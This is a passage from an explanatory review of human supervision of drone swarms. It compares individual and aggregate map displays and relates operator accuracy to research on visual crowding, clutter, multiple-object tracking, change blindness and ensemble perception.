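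Another possibility is that the dots discouraged people from checking the numbers. The streams of drones gave a rough idea of which site was winning, and Roundtree and colleagues suggest that this is why users of the individual display relied less on the windows. Yet those who clicked on more site windows shortly before a comprehension question tended to answer it better (r = 0.37). If operators often relied on the rough impression when it wasn't good enough, hiding the drones would help by getting them to check the more exact numbers. A designer could get the same benefit by putting the numbers on the icons and keeping the dots.

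### What else differed between the groups

Besides hiding the dots, the aggregate display showed support on each site's icon and used a moving outline to show a collective on its way to a new site. The individual display had neither feature. Because the study removed the dots and enriched the icons together, we can't tell which change mattered. Testing this would require some operators to use the richer icons with the dots switched on.

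Labels may also have affected the results. Users of the individual display often confused the hubs' Roman numerals with the sites' ordinary numbers. Both displays used these labels, but the individual display put them in the middle of similar plain boxes. On the aggregate display, hubs and sites had different shapes, with labels in different places. A user who confused Collective IV with Target 4 would answer wrongly no matter how many drones were on the map.

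The two experiments also used different software and different monitors. Nobody recorded the size of the aggregate display's monitor, so the researchers calculated that display's clutter using the other monitor's dimensions. If the aggregate display's monitor was larger or sharper, its users had an advantage unrelated to how the drones were shown.

The task seems to have been equally hard in both programs. Without an operator, the simulations differed by less than one percentage point in correct choices and by about half a second in decision time. Differences between the participants probably don't explain the result either. Display assignment wasn't random, because it depended on the participants' university. But the Oregon State group, which used the individual display, rated themselves higher at video games (4.6 against 3.6 out of 7) and did slightly better at mental rotation. If anything,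 both differences should have helped the individual display.

Practice is a more serious problem. The preprint describes a single order of trials for everyone, but Roundtree and colleagues give different orders for the two experiments. At Oregon State, people began with the trial in the table. At Vanderbilt, people did that trial and another with an older decision model, in random order. So about half of the aggregate group had probably completed a full trial with the same display and a similar task before the one in the table.

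The next trial at Oregon State gives a rough idea of how much practice matters. The same people answered 68.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.3%. Their perception score rose from 58.6% to 80.0%, but their comprehension and projection scores fell. The drones also followed a different decision model in that trial, so practice was not the only change. Still, the three-point overall gain suggests that practice accounts for only a small part of a 25-point gap, though it may account for more of the gap in perception.

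The groups may not have had quite the same mix of questions either. The design called for five perception questions, so scores should be multiples of 20%. Scores on the individual display are, but the lowest perception score on the aggregate display is 66.7%.

Every operator supervised the same number of drones, so the comparison can't show whether the gap between the displays changes as a collective gets larger. Roundtree and colleagues expect the benefit of watching the drones to disappear in very large collectives, but they did not test this.

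### Does the result depend on how the drones decide?

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* reports another trial with the same 56 participants, so it tests the two displays further but is not an independent replication. It also has most of the same confounds.

In the trial described so far, the drones could reach a decision on their own. In the additional trial they followed a *baseline model*, in which they could search for and evaluate sites but could not build a consensus. They reached a decision only if the operator built support for a site with repeated *investigate* commands and then issued *decide*.

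| Measure | Individual, drones decide | Aggregate, drones decide | Individual, baseline model | Aggregate, baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 88.5% |
| Average decision time | 4.32 minutes | 3.97 minutes | 5.67 minutes | 5.32 minutes |
| Probe questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
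| *Investigate* commands per decision | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| Global clutter while answering | 30.1% | 31.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |

The aggregate display did better again, and on hard decisions its lead grew from 15 to 28 percentage points. A plausible reason is that drones that can decide for themselves partly make up for an operator who misreads the map, while under the baseline model the decision depends entirely on the operator's judgement. Users of the individual display also issued almost twice as many *investigate* commands per decision, without getting better results.

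Practice could also have contributed here, since the Vanderbilt group had already completed two trials and the Oregon State group only one. But the lead in correct choices is large, and global clutter no longer differed significantly between the displays. This is further evidence that the amount of covered screen did not explain the difference in performance.

This time the difference in overall workload was statistically significant. It doesn't depend entirely on how well people thought they had done, because the totals still differ without the performance scale, at 51.3 for the individual display and 45.5 for the aggregate one. However, users of the aggregate display were more frustrated (7.1 against 3.8), the reverse of the pattern in the other trial.

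Roundtree and colleagues conclude that no single combination of model and display was best. However, the aggregate display had the better average on choices, speed and probe answers under both models, so the trade-off is mostly between the models. With the aggregate display, decisions were fastest when the drones made them. They were most accurate when the operator made them, but took about 80 seconds longer.

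The individual display did better on some measures of how people used the interface. Its users issued fewer *decide* commands when the drones could decide for themselves, and they were in the middle of an action less often when asked a probe question (13% of the time, compared with 47%). Roundtree and colleagues count both as signs of better usability, but that interpretation is uncertain, because an operator who steps in more often may be meddling or may have noticed more that needs correcting. In this study, the group that stepped in more often made better choices.

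A clearer problem for the aggregate display was the *abandon* command. When its users told a collective to abandon a site, that site was the best one available 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the individual display, though the difference was not significant. Both figures are higher than the roughly 25% expected if users had abandoned one of the four sites at random.

Some of these commands may have been deliberate, because an operator who wants to keep two collectives apart may have to turn one away from a good site. Operators also used the command in only about one decision in ten, so each person's percentage is based on very few cases. But the researchers suspected that the icons were partly at fault. The aggregate display used only half of each square to show a site's value, and differences in shading may have been too subtle to tell a good site from a slightly better one.

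### Better icons for the aggregate display

Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams redesigned those icons in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (2024). They replaced the hub's four shaded quarters with a progress bar. Its yellow part shows how many drones favour the leading site, with the site's number beneath it, and a dotted line marks the 50% needed for a decision. An orange part grows as drones commit. A red cross now covers an abandoned site, which previously had only a red outline.

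They also added a preview of what a command would do. In the *Simple* version, a tick, a dash or a prohibition sign shows whether the command would help, make no difference or do harm. The *Informed* version has a second bar for the likelihood that the collective will choose the best site, and arrows and shading that show how far a command would move each bar. In both versions, a rule of thumb generates the forecast from the current state of the vote.

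Twenty-five people took part, and they used both versions. The researchers compared them with the earlier results for the old aggregate display.

| Measure | Old icons | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site, as a share of abandoned sites | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| *Abandon* commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| All commands per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Best site chosen | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
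| Average value of chosen site | 92.1 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Average decision time | 4.0 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Probe questions answered correctly | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |

The share of *abandon* commands that targeted the best site fell sharply, which suggests that people better understood what they were giving up. But they also used the command at least ten times as often, so the number of best sites abandoned probably didn't fall. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4 per 100 decisions with the old icons, 7 with the Simple version and 17 with the Informed version. This may partly explain why operators chose the best site hardly more often than before.

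The lower probe scores don't necessarily mean that the new icons were worse, because the researchers had also made the questions harder. "Is Site 16 likely to be selected by Swarm III?", which a guess gets right half the time, became "Which Swarm can select the optimal site faster by investigating Site 16?", which has four possible answers. The task was harder too. In the older experiment, sites disappeared as collectives moved to them, so later decisions often involved fewer options. In the new one, every collective always had at least four sites to choose from. The harder task probably also explains the slower decisions, and it makes the unchanged rate of correct choices somewhat more impressive.

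Still, the 26-point drop is about as large as the gap between the individual and aggregate displays in the original comparison. Probe accuracy evidently depends heavily on the questions and the task, so a difference between two experiments calls for caution even when their questions are nearly the same.

Bhagat Smith and colleagues report that the new icons also reduced the need for information windows. Right-clicks, which open and close the windows, fell from 82 to about 12 per person for sites and stayed at roughly 30 for hubs. However, the old counts seem to cover an easy and a hard session together, whereas the new ones are averages for a single session. Doubling the new counts to make them comparable still gives a large reduction for sites, from 82 to between 22 and 25, but an increase for hubs, from 31 to between 55 and 75.

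The comparison between the two new versions is more reliable, because the same people used both on the same task. On hard problems, 14.3% of the sites they abandoned with the Informed version were the best one, compared with 6.5% with the Simple version. Bhagat Smith and colleagues think that the arrows may have been confusing and that a tick or a prohibition sign was easier to understand. Yet on these problems people also ended up at slightly more valuable sites with the Informed version (97.0 against 95.9). Both differences were statistically significant.

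## Why are objects away from the point of gaze harder to find?

Operators answered more questions correctly without the dots, and covered area does not explain why. Objects on a map can also interfere with one another depending on where the operator is looking, and no measure of covered area includes this effect. When a question about Target 3 comes up, an operator who is busy with Collective IV has to find a small numbered square elsewhere on the map, and will see it poorly until they look directly at it.

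The *point of gaze* is where on the screen the eyes are aimed, and an object's *eccentricity* is the angle between the object and that point. The farther a target is from the point of gaze when people start searching, the longer they take to find it and the more often they miss it. Researchers call this the *eccentricity effect*. It occurs partly because people see less fine detail away from the point of gaze, but on a busy map the objects around the target probably contribute more.

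### Detecting an object and identifying it

Sharpness of vision, or *acuity*, falls steadily with eccentricity. According to figures quoted by Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, the smallest letter a person can read doubles in size by 2.72 degrees from the point of gaze, and it keeps growing at the same rate:

smallest size at eccentricity E = smallest size at the point of gaze × (1 + E ÷ 2.72)

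To be readable, a letter 19 degrees from the point of gaze has to be eight times as large as one at the point of gaze. A person with normal vision can just read a letter a twelfth of a degree tall when looking straight at it, so at 19 degrees it would have to be two-thirds of a degree tall, or about 27 pixels on a 24-inch screen seen from 60 centimetres. The site squares in the experiment by Roundtree and colleagues were only about 41 pixels wide, so their labels may have been hard to read at 19 degrees even on an empty map.

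Detecting a square takes much less detail than reading its number. *Crowding* is the failure to identify an object away from the point of gaze because other objects lie near it. People can usually still tell that something is there, but not which features belong to which object.

*Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System* (2021) distinguishes crowding from blur by comparing a letter on its own with one that has close neighbours. Enough blur to make the crowded letter hard to read also makes the lone letter hard to read, but in peripheral vision the lone letter can stay readable when the crowded one does not. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin wrote in 1976 that things seen this way "lose the quality of 'form'".

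*SideEye* (2017), a simulator of peripheral vision, rests on the view that crowding limits sight away from the point of gaze far more than the loss of acuity or colour vision does. According to the leading theory, the visual system pools features over regions that grow with distance from the point of gaze. An operator looking elsewhere on the map would then get a rough impression of many green dots on the left, without a clear view of any one of them. A display of individual agents seen in peripheral vision is therefore something like an aggregate display, but without the exact counts.

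Staring longer without moving the eyes may not help an operator identify a crowded object in peripheral vision. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) proposes that the brain can retrieve more detail about what is at the point of gaze, but not about what is in the periphery. If this theory is right, the operator has to look directly at the object to identify it.

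### Bouma's rule

In 1970 the Dutch researcher Herman Bouma measured how close neighbours have to be to interfere, in an experiment that Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021) revisited in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*. Bouma flashed a small letter to the left or right of the point of gaze for 200 milliseconds, either alone or between two copies of the letter x. When the letter was 5 degrees from the point of gaze, people named it correctly about 80% of the time if it was alone. They did just as well when a gap of about 2.4 degrees separated it from each x, but accuracy fell below 60% when the gap was about 1.5 degrees.

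*Bouma's rule* is that neighbours interfere with an object if they lie within roughly half its eccentricity (its distance from the point of gaze). An object 10 degrees out needs about 5 degrees of clear space around it. The object's size hardly matters, so enlarging the icons without moving them apart does not remove crowding.

The fraction depends partly on how much loss of accuracy counts as interference. When Coates and colleagues refitted Bouma's data, the critical distance was 0.15 to 0.3 of the eccentricity if accuracy could fall to 60% of its uncrowded level, and 0.6 to 0.7 if it could fall only to 90%. Bouma later gave the fraction as 0.4 to 0.5.

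In *Crowding by Invisible Flankers*, two observers judged striped patches whose neighbours they could not consciously see. The neighbours still interfered, at distances of 1.3 to 1.5 degrees for a patch 4 degrees from the point of gaze and 3.2 to 4.1 degrees for one 8 degrees away. The paper describes the results as consistent with interference distances of 0.4 to 0.5 times the patch's distance from the point of gaze, but five of the six measurements are between 0.33 and 0.39.

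Kurzawski and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 people. They flashed rows of three letters for 150 milliseconds and used an eye tracker to make sure people kept looking at a central cross. After adjusting for differences in method, they put the fraction at 0.24 for objects to the right of the point of gaze whose neighbours were in line with that point. The same adjustment lowers Bouma's value to 0.35, and the average over five modern studies is 0.30.

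Interference from neighbours also depends on direction. Neighbours on the line between the gaze and the object interfere from about twice as far away as neighbours to either side of it. Critical distances are about 40% shorter for objects to the left or right of the gaze than for objects above or below it. An operator looking at the middle of the map should therefore identify a site near the left or right edge more easily than one equally far above or below the middle.

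### Crowding on the operator's map

When users of the individual display answered a question, the median distance between their clicks and the object in question was 758 pixels. If the screen was a 24-inch monitor, 1,920 pixels wide and about 53 centimetres across, that distance was about 21 centimetres. If the operator was also looking at the place of the click from 60 centimetres away, the object's eccentricity was about 19 degrees (arctan(21 ÷ 60)).

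By Bouma's rule, anything within 9.6 degrees of the object could crowd it. On the side nearer the gaze, this zone ends 9.6 degrees, or 368 pixels, from the point of gaze, so items up to 390 pixels nearer the gaze than the object could interfere with it. The newer values shrink this distance considerably.

| Fraction of eccentricity | Where it comes from | Critical distance at 19 degrees | Reach towards the gaze |
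|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Bouma's rule | 9.6 degrees | 390 pixels |
| 0.35 | Bouma's data, adjusted | 6.7 degrees | 276 pixels |
| 0.30 | average of five modern studies | 5.8 degrees | 238 pixels |
| 0.24 | Kurzawski and colleagues | 4.6 degrees | 191 pixels |

A collective's 200 drones search a circle with a radius of 254 pixels around their hub. Even with the smallest value, roughly 60 of them would lie close enough to crowd the hub if they spread evenly over the circle and the zone is about half as wide as it is long. With Bouma's original rule, most of the 200 would.

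*Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* gives a way to work out how many letters a person could identify without moving the eyes. It adds a small constant to the rule, so that the critical distance does not shrink to zero at the point of gaze:

critical distance = b × (E + 0.24 degrees)

Here b is the fraction from the table. Each letter needs an area equal to the critical distance along the line of sight multiplied by the critical distance across it, and the total is the number of these areas that fit. With b at 0.24, about 740 perfectly spaced letters fit within 19 degrees of the gaze. More than 460 of them lie in the central 5 degrees, which is a fifteenth of the area. With b at 0.5, the total falls to about 170. Real drones are not perfectly spaced, so no one could identify all 800 in a single glance.

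These figures probably overstate how much the dots interfere with labels, because they describe letters next to other letters. Crowding is stronger when the neighbours look more like the object. A dot does not look much like a site's number, while another site's number or a hub's Roman numeral is more similar. The plain boxes on the individual display may therefore have crowded one another more than the drones crowded them.

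Colour probably adds to the interference where green drones surround a green site. An abandoned site's red outline should be less affected, since no drone was red. *Visual Search*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how an item with a unique colour seems to grab attention at once, or "pop out". A designer could reserve one colour for things the operator has to find, though this stops working once many objects have that colour.

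### When busy displays narrow the field of view

Acuity and crowding limit what a person can see, but how much of that information the person uses also varies from moment to moment. The *useful field of view* is the region around the point of gaze from which a person takes in information during a single pause of the eyes. Its size depends on the task and is often much smaller than the full visual field.

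In 1965 the psychologist Norman Mackworth flashed three letters for a tenth of a second and varied the distance between them. People could easily compare letters 10 degrees apart. When Mackworth added extra letters as "noise", people recognised the three only if they were within 2 degrees of each other, a narrowing known as *tunnel vision*. Crowding by the extra letters may have caused some of this narrowing.

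Crowding is less likely to explain the results of an experiment that Mackworth and two colleagues had published a year earlier, which displayed only two dials. People looking at one dial failed to detect an occasional signal on the other, although the dials' centres were only 6 degrees apart. On the operator's screen, 6 degrees is about 230 pixels, which is less than a single collective's search radius.

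Extra load does not always shrink the useful field of view, though researchers often assume it does. In *Impairing the useful field of view in natural scenes*, Ringer, Throneburg and colleagues (2016) scaled their test patterns so that people judged near and far ones equally well, then added a second task. A letter task at the point of gaze hurt performance more for the far patterns, which is tunnel vision. A memory task done by ear hurt it about equally at all distances. Ringer and colleagues point out that most experiments had not corrected for the ordinary loss of detail away from the point of gaze, so they could not easily tell a narrowing of attention from an equal loss everywhere.

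If this carries over to supervision, reading a table in an information window should make an operator less likely to notice a change at the edge of the map, and remembering a spoken instruction should make the whole map somewhat harder to follow. Users of the aggregate display kept site windows open longer, so hiding the drones doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of load.

### How clutter slows search on charts

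The search experiments with displays most like an operator's map used aeronautical charts. In Beck, Lohrenz and Trafton (2009), *A Measure of Search Efficiency in a Real World Search Task*, 47 undergraduates looked for an elevation marker with a single bump among 4, 8 or 16 markers with two bumps. Each person searched 36 charts, with up to 60 seconds for each. The charts had low, medium or high global clutter, and the target was in either a more or a less cluttered spot.

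They measured clutter with an algorithm based on colour. It groups nearby pixels of similar colour and calculates how densely each group fills its area (D) and how much its colour differs from that of adjacent groups (S):

clutter = 15 × (1 − D) × exp(−6.3 × exp(−S ÷ 10))

Scattered patches in contrasting colours score highest. If D is 0.5, raising S from 10 to 30 raises the score from 0.7 to 5.5. So, unlike covered area, this measure would score the same drones higher in four colours than in one.

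The table shows search times calculated from the lines the researchers fitted to their results, along with the average clutter score for each group of charts.

| Global clutter | Target in a less cluttered spot | Target in a more cluttered spot |
|---|---|---|
| Low (3.0) | 6.5 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Medium (6.0) | 11.6 seconds | 21.7 seconds |
| High (8.5) | 15.9 seconds | 30.5 seconds |

Global clutter slowed search more when the target's surroundings were also cluttered. Beck and colleagues explain this with a two-stage account of search, in which people first pick out places that might hold the target and then inspect them one by one, starting with the most promising. A cluttered chart has more such places, and a target in a cluttered spot looks less promising, so people reach it late.

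The hardest searches were probably harder than they appear in the table, because the comparison of global and local clutter leaves out five people who had no correct answers for targets in cluttered spots on the most cluttered charts. Over the whole experiment, people found the target in 78% of searches.

The number of similar markers did not detectably affect search time on the charts. In a second experiment, 55 other students searched for the same markers on a blank background, and each extra marker added about 37 milliseconds. Going from 4 markers to 16 would therefore add less than half a second, which would be easy to miss among searches that took 6 to 30 seconds. Extra drones may still slow an operator's search, because the charts were already full of other marks, whereas 800 drones may make up much of the detail on an operator's map.

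In a third experiment, reported in *Measuring search efficiency in complex visual search tasks* (Beck, Lohrenz and Trafton, 2010), clutter mattered much less when the target stood out strongly. When it did not stand out, people made more fixations on the more cluttered charts. Expertise does not seem to remove the problem, since clutter also slowed pilots who searched such charts. The pilots took longer than undergraduates but were more accurate.

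Making a target stand out works only if the designer knows in advance what the operator will need to find. Highlighting Target 3 helps the operator answer a question about Target 3, but may make it harder to answer the next question, about Target 7.

### What eye trackers show on working displays

*Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter* uses eye movements to separate the time people take to first look at a target from the time they then take to recognize it. Search time combines the two, so it can't show which one clutter delays. A more visible icon could shorten the first stage, and a clearer label could shorten the second.

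Harder searches generally take more fixations. *How field of view impacts visual search strategies* reports that, with items 10 degrees apart, people averaged 8.7 fixations in an easy search and 11.4 in a hard one. These averages include unusually long trials that the researchers later removed. Each extra fixation takes only a fraction of a second, but during that time an operator supervising a moving collective misses some of what happens elsewhere.

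Air-traffic control is closer to supervising a collective, since the controller also watches many moving objects on a map. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, from December 2025, varied the number of flights and traffic complexity separately in a simulator. The 24 participants made more fixations when the traffic was more complex, but the number of flights alone had no effect.

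As complexity rose, the controllers looked less often outside their own sector. This resembles tunnel vision, but it may have been good judgement, because the conflicts they had to resolve were inside the sector. Eye movements alone can't show what they would have noticed elsewhere. The numbers of flights were also far below 800, so the lack of a traffic effect may not hold for a large collective.

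Video-conference screens are less like a drone map, but their users also have to find a small symbol among many similar tiles. In *The effect of background clutter on visual search* (2025), people did worse at finding a highlighted speaker or a raised-hand symbol as the backgrounds became more complex and varied.

Software can use an eye tracker to direct an operator's attention. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students supervised simulated drones on a command display that tracked the students' gaze and alerted them to changes they had missed. They performed better overall with this help. They also spent less time looking at the panel that showed a convoy's health, which suggests that they could keep track of it with less checking.

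This approach leaves every object on the screen and reduces some of the harm when the operator misses one. It would be worth trying on an individual display, especially for tasks in which the operator still needs the drones' positions. The students had relevant training, though, so the benefit may differ for novices.

### Did distance matter in the collective experiment?

Only one result from the comparison of displays bears directly on eccentricity. On the individual display, people answered perception questions slightly less accurately when they had clicked farther from the object in question during the preceding 15 seconds (r = −0.18, p = 0.04). Roundtree and colleagues suggest that clutter or the movement of the drones might make distant objects harder to identify.

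The correlation is small, with distance accounting for about 3% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). It is also the only significant one among 24 correlations between distance and accuracy. Roundtree and colleagues tested three periods (before, during and after each question), both displays, and all questions together as well as each of the three kinds. If the tests were independent and distance had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 71%.

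The p-value may be too low. A correlation of this size with p = 0.04 implies about 130 answers, but these came from only 28 people, so they were not independent.

The pattern did not recur when the same people supervised drones that could not build a consensus. In that trial, Roundtree and colleagues report no correlation between distance and accuracy for the individual display. They report two positive correlations for the aggregate display, r = 0.14 while the question was being asked and r = 0.16 during the answer. Taken at face value, these would mean people were more accurate when they clicked farther away, which is hard to explain by eyesight.

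Clicks are also a poor substitute for gaze. Roundtree and colleagues had no eye tracker, and their operators clicked only occasionally, while people move their eyes several times a second. An operator has no reason to keep looking at the last click, and would naturally look for Target 3 after hearing a question about it. Even in the laboratory of Kurzawski and colleagues, people seem to have glanced away from the cross when nobody monitored their eyes. Their measured crowding fraction was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for a group whose gaze the researchers checked.

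The correlation may instead reflect what the operator was doing just before the question. Someone who had been clicking near Target 3 may already have known which collectives were investigating it, while someone working across the map would have had to find out. This would produce the same correlation even if the operator could see every part of the screen equally well. The experimenters didn't assign the distances, so the data can't separate the effect of recent attention to a site from the visual effect of eccentricity.

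Distance alone can't explain the accuracy gap between the displays either. Before perception questions, users of the aggregate display clicked farther from the object on average (826 pixels, against 760 for the other display), yet they answered far more of those questions correctly. The monitors may have differed in size, so the same number of pixels may not mean the same visual angle. Still, the experiment can't rule out that distance hurt accuracy only when the dots were present, which would fit these results.

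Roundtree and colleagues recommend using an eye tracker and asking operators about objects at different distances from where they are looking. If the dots cause crowding, switching them off without changing the icons should help most with objects that were far from the operator's gaze and had many drones around them, and hardly at all with objects the operator was already looking at.

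## How much of a moving swarm can a person take in?

An operator can't follow every drone in a group, even when looking straight at them, because people can track only a few moving objects at a time and often miss changes to the rest. They are far better at seeing what a group is doing as a whole. Walker found that viewers could often name the behaviour of 2,048 simulated robots even when about 85% of them were moving at random. An operator watching a display of every robot may therefore be very good at judging whether the swarm is gathering but very bad at noticing whether a particular robot is still working.

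### Following a few agents at once

Psychologists study the first ability with a task called *multiple-object tracking*. Several identical objects appear on a screen, and some flash to mark them as targets. Then the flashing stops and all the objects move. The targets now look like the other objects, so the viewer can pick them out only by having followed them from the start.

The task goes back to *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988), in which seven students watched ten white plus signs. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction every few hundred milliseconds. Now and then a sign briefly turned into a solid square, and the student had to press a key if that sign was a target. The trial ended if an eye tracker detected the student looking away from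 the centre. With five targets, the students still responded correctly 85.6% of the time, though the error rate ranged from 6% for the best student to 28% for the worst.

Pylyshyn and Storm used a second experiment to test whether the students could have been jumping quickly from one target to the next, updating a remembered position each time, instead of following all five at once. They calculated that this strategy would produce at most about 40% accuracy, even with generous assumptions about how fast attention moves, but people reached 87%. They proposed that vision has a small, fixed set of pointers that stick to objects as they move. Later experiments often found a limit of about four objects, which seemed to fit this theory.

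Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, had each person find the highest speed at which they could follow one of sixteen moving circles, then two, and so on up to eight. The speed limit fell with every added target, and going from one target to two already reduced it by 30%. If people tracked objects with a fixed set of four pointers, they should follow four as easily as one and then fail at the fifth, but the results showed no sudden break at four.

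When Alvarez and Franconeri plotted the speed limit against the logarithm of the number of targets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line that reached zero at about eight targets. That line amounts to roughly:

speed limit for n targets = speed limit for one target × (1 − log₂ n ÷ 3)

By this formula, a person can follow two targets at about two-thirds of the top speed for one, four at one-third, and eight only if they are almost still. Capacity therefore depends on speed, and the figure of "about four" reflects typical laboratory displays more than a fixed limit of human vision.

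It also depends on spacing. In a second experiment, people followed four of eight circles for 12 seconds and then clicked on the four they thought were the targets. Lucky clicks inflate the score, so Alvarez and Franconeri estimated the number of objects really tracked, C, from this equation:

share correct = (C + (n − C) × (n − C) ÷ (m − C)) ÷ n

Here n is the number of targets and m is the number of objects on the screen. Someone who tracks three of four targets among eight objects has to guess the fourth from the other five, so on average they get 3.2 right, or 80%.

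| Smallest gap between circles | Tracked at 7 degrees per second | Tracked at 14 degrees per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4.67 degrees | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.67 degrees | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Doubling the circles' speed barely changed how many a viewer could track when they stayed well apart, but reduced that number by almost one when they could come close together. Alvarez and Franconeri suggest that attention covers a small region around each target, and that this region has to grow when there are more targets or they move faster. If another object enters the region, the viewer may start following that object instead.

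Researchers disagree about whether spacing alone limits how well people track moving objects. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* reports that large changes in speed and tracking time did not affect performance as long as the distribution of spacing stayed the same. But *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports that even when objects were widely separated, people could follow two targets only at a much lower speed than one, which is hard to explain by spacing alone.

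The dispute may not matter much for an operator's map, because the drones on it are slow and close together. If the simulator in the experiment by Roundtree and colleagues ran in real time, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour crossed the map at about 8.5 pixels a second. On a 24-inch monitor seen from 60 centimetres, that is 0.2 degrees a second, a small fraction of the speed Alvarez and Franconeri called slow. If 200 drones spread at random over their search circle, the average distance between nearest neighbours is about 16 pixels, or 0.4 degrees, while the objects in the two laboratory studies never came closer than 0.67 degrees.

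Dots of the same colour can also overlap on the map, and when they separate, nothing on the screen shows which drone is which. An operator could probably follow three or four drones across open ground to a distant site, but hardly any near the hub. Four drones are 2% of one collective and 0.5% of all 800.

In *Attending to Moving Objects*, a review of this research, Holcombe (2023) reports that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own tracking limit, so two drones on each side of the point of gaze should be easier to follow on a map than four on one side. Holcombe also reports that people keep track of an object's position better than its colour or shape, so an operator may still be following the right drone but have forgotten whether it was yellow or green.

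### Changes that people miss

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change that is easy to see once someone points it out. It usually happens when attention is elsewhere, or when something hides the brief flicker that would normally draw the eye to it.

*Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* tested how well people notice icons appearing or vanishing on a military map when they are watching for such changes. They noticed 79.6% of changes that happened alone. The rate fell to 69.3% when two other icons changed at the same moment, and people noticed all three changes only 37% of the time. If noticing each change were independent, they would notice all three about 33% of the time (0.693³), so noticing one change apparently did little to help people find the others. Disappearances were harder to notice than appearances, which is a problem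 for a supervisor because a drone that crashes or loses its radio link may vanish from the map.

Hunt and colleagues tested how well 34 people recruited online could spot a drone disappearing from a moving swarm. In each seven-second clip, a flock of red, blue, green and yellow drones crossed a map, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds in. The viewer then named its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7.

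In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. For each swarm size, the researchers compared clips that followed a change with clips that followed another clip of the same size, so the effects they describe come from the change and not the size itself.

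| Change from the previous clip | Accuracy | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 more drones | no clear pattern | the same or lower |
| 2 or 4 fewer drones | no clear pattern | the same or higher |
| 8 more drones | lower | no consistent difference |
| 8 fewer drones | higher | no consistent difference |

People rated the workload of watching 12 drones no higher, and sometimes lower, when they had just watched 10 than when they had just watched 12. Hunt and colleagues think that a small increase helps people adjust, while the effort of watching a larger swarm carries over after a small decrease. A large change seems to remove both effects. The accuracy pattern still held when the number changed by 12 drones. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful, and one felt "panicked" when the number changed.

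The evidence that small changes don't affect accuracy is weak. Each percentage in the first study's comparisons rests on 64 answers (16 people, four clips each). If people were right about half the time, each percentage has a standard error of about 6 points and the difference between two has a standard error of about 9, so a loss of five points would be easy to miss. The finding for changes of eight drones is a little firmer because all six comparisons went in the same direction. If each were equally likely to go either way, all six would go in that direction once in 64 times. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests for either result.

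Viewers could also do the task without following the drone that vanished. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a viewer could do better by noticing that there were fewer red dots than before. In the second study the colours were balanced, so with 24 drones the red group would shrink from six to five. Noticing that change is much easier than working out which drone has gone. An operator with 200 drones in each collective would have to notice a drop from, say, 50 to 49.

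Motion can also hide changes in the colour of a dot. In *Motion silences awareness of visual change* (2011), Suchow and Alvarez describe an illusion in which objects that keep changing in hue, brightness, size or shape appear to stop changing when they move. *Spatiotemporal flicker detector model of motion silencing* describes the display as a ring of a hundred small dots around a central mark. The changes are easy to see while the ring is still, but they seem to disappear when it starts to rotate, even to people who are paying attention and know that the dots are changing.

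In *The "motion silencing" illusion results from global motion and crowding*, Turi and Burr (2013) attribute the illusion to the dots' shared motion combined with crowding. They placed a ring of target dots between two rings of similarly moving dots and asked people which of two presentations showed the targets changing size.

If the illusion carries over to the individual display, an operator watching a stream of drones could miss many of them turning from yellow to green, but could still see that they are now green. It may not carry over well, because the dots in the illusion move quickly and change gradually, while the drones on the map move slowly and presumably change colour all at once. An easy test would be to stop the drones and ask operators whether any had changed.

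### Seeing the group as a whole

*Ensemble perception* is the ability to estimate quickly the average position, direction or spread of a set of objects without examining each one. The average can be accurate even when the impression of each object is poor, because the errors partly cancel. If a viewer misjudges each object's direction by about 30 degrees, and the errors are independent, the average over n objects is off by about 30 ÷ √n degrees, or 3 degrees for 100 objects. People probably don't combine the directions that efficiently, but averaging can still make a larger swarm easier to read as a group even as its members become harder to follow.

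People also group objects that move together, an effect psychologists call *common fate*. A few dots drifting the same way stand out among randomly moving dots, even though a still frame wouldn't show which dots they are. According to Walker, earlier research found that people could detect simple motion in a common direction with up to 97% of the dots moving at random.

Swarms usually move in more complicated ways, so Walker tested how well people recognise three standard behaviours. In *rendezvous* the robots gather at a point, in *flocking* they settle on a shared direction, and in *dispersion* they spread out. Seventy-two people, recruited online, watched videos of up to 20 seconds, each showing 2,048 simulated robots, and said which behaviour they saw. In every video, some robots ignored their neighbours and moved at random.

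The share of robots moving at random began at 50%. After a correct answer, it rose halfway to 100% the next time that behaviour came up, so two correct answers in a row raised it to 75% and then 87.5%. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back to 50%. Each person saw each behaviour six times, along with six videos in which every robot moved at random.

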